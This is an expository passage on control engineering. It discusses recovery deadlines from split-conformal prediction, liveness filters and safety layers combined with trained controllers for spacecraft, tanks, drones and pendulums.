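A safety layer that takes over at the first breach of a limit and never gives control back leaves some controllers no chance to adapt to a fault. Suppose a fault reverses one of a spacecraft's actuators, so that a command to turn left turns it right. An adaptive controller can discover this only by moving the spacecraft and observing the result, so it has to make things worse before it can improve them.

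Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, found that such a permanent takeover can suppress even a capable controller. In simulation, his adaptive controller recovered from 97.8% of actuator reversals and 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that did not detect faults recovered from none. Shojaei therefore gave the adaptive controller a recovery deadline. It may leave the safe region briefly, but the safety layer takes over if it does not return in time. With this rule, the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the safety layer still caught failures to recover.

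The deadline comes from split-conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning past results into limits. Suppose engineers record 99 successful recoveries and sort them from shortest to longest, and the 95th takes 40 seconds. If the next successful recovery comes from the same mix of conditions, it has at least a 95% chance of taking no more than 40 seconds. The engineers can use 40 seconds as the deadline and expect to interrupt at most about one successful recovery in 20.

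This probability describes how long good recoveries take, but it does not limit the harm from a bad one, which can continue for the full 40 seconds. A spacecraft may be able to turn the wrong way for that long without damage. A full water tank with an inflow of 0.5 and an outflow of 0.1 cubic metres a minute would spill about 270 litres in that time. A recovery deadline is therefore suitable only for limits that the plant can safely exceed for a while. The tank could have a recovery deadline for a depth limit of 1.6 metres, provided an interlock still closed the inlet at 1.8 metres, however much time remained.

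The method also depends on new faults resembling the recorded ones. On faults outside its training range, Shojaei's controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time, even after further training. Adding four times as much data from the same conditions made it worse, so engineers need data from a wider variety of faults.

Deadlines can also come from a model of the plant. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that lets a machine leave a region only while a backup controller can still return it within a fixed time. In one example, a drone can measure its position only in separate stretches of its route. An ordinary barrier filter would keep it in the first stretch, but the new filter lets it cross the gaps. If the model is right, the machine is guaranteed to return in time. As with Shojaei's deadline, though, the region must be one the machine can safely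 leave.

The proven time limit for a recovery can be much longer than the recovery takes. In a simulation from *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), an adaptive controller brought the system back to the safe set in 0.528 seconds, while the proven limit was 2.324 seconds. If the command layer waited for the proven limit before overriding, it would never interrupt a recovery that was going to succeed, but it would let a failed one run more than four times as long as the simulated recovery took.

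### Training and limits together

Haroon and colleagues made one of the few comparisons of training, fixed safety rules and a combination of the two. Their controllers balanced a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone, and had to make as few control updates as possible. A longer interval between updates reduces computing and communication, but the controlled system may become unstable before the next update.

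A conventional controller with a stability rule was safe but cautious, and a model trained with a safety layer on waited 1.45 to 3.51 times as long between updates. A model with a safety constraint only on its average behaviour had intervals 21% to 52% shorter than the model with the safety layer, and its violation rate reached 35%. Removing the safety layer also shortened the intervals and made the plants less steady. Combining the model with the safety layer clearly worked best here, although these were simulations of simple plants with well-understood fallback controllers. PPO performed poorly in this study, unlike in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, so the best learning algorithm probably depends on the task.

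The combination mainly improves the plant's performance. Its strongest safety guarantee still comes from the command layer, which can provide it only with a verified fallback or a proven limit. A learned filter such as FAITH's may make some of the same errors as the task model because both learn from the same simulator. A dangerous plant therefore also needs an independent interlock.

Training with the filter on is worthwhile when the filter will stay on in use. The owner should penalise the model during training when the filter corrects it, then test the model in simulation with the filter off to see what would happen if the filter failed. If an engineer later tightens one of the filter's limits, the new limit applies at once, but the model may work less smoothly until someone retrains it.
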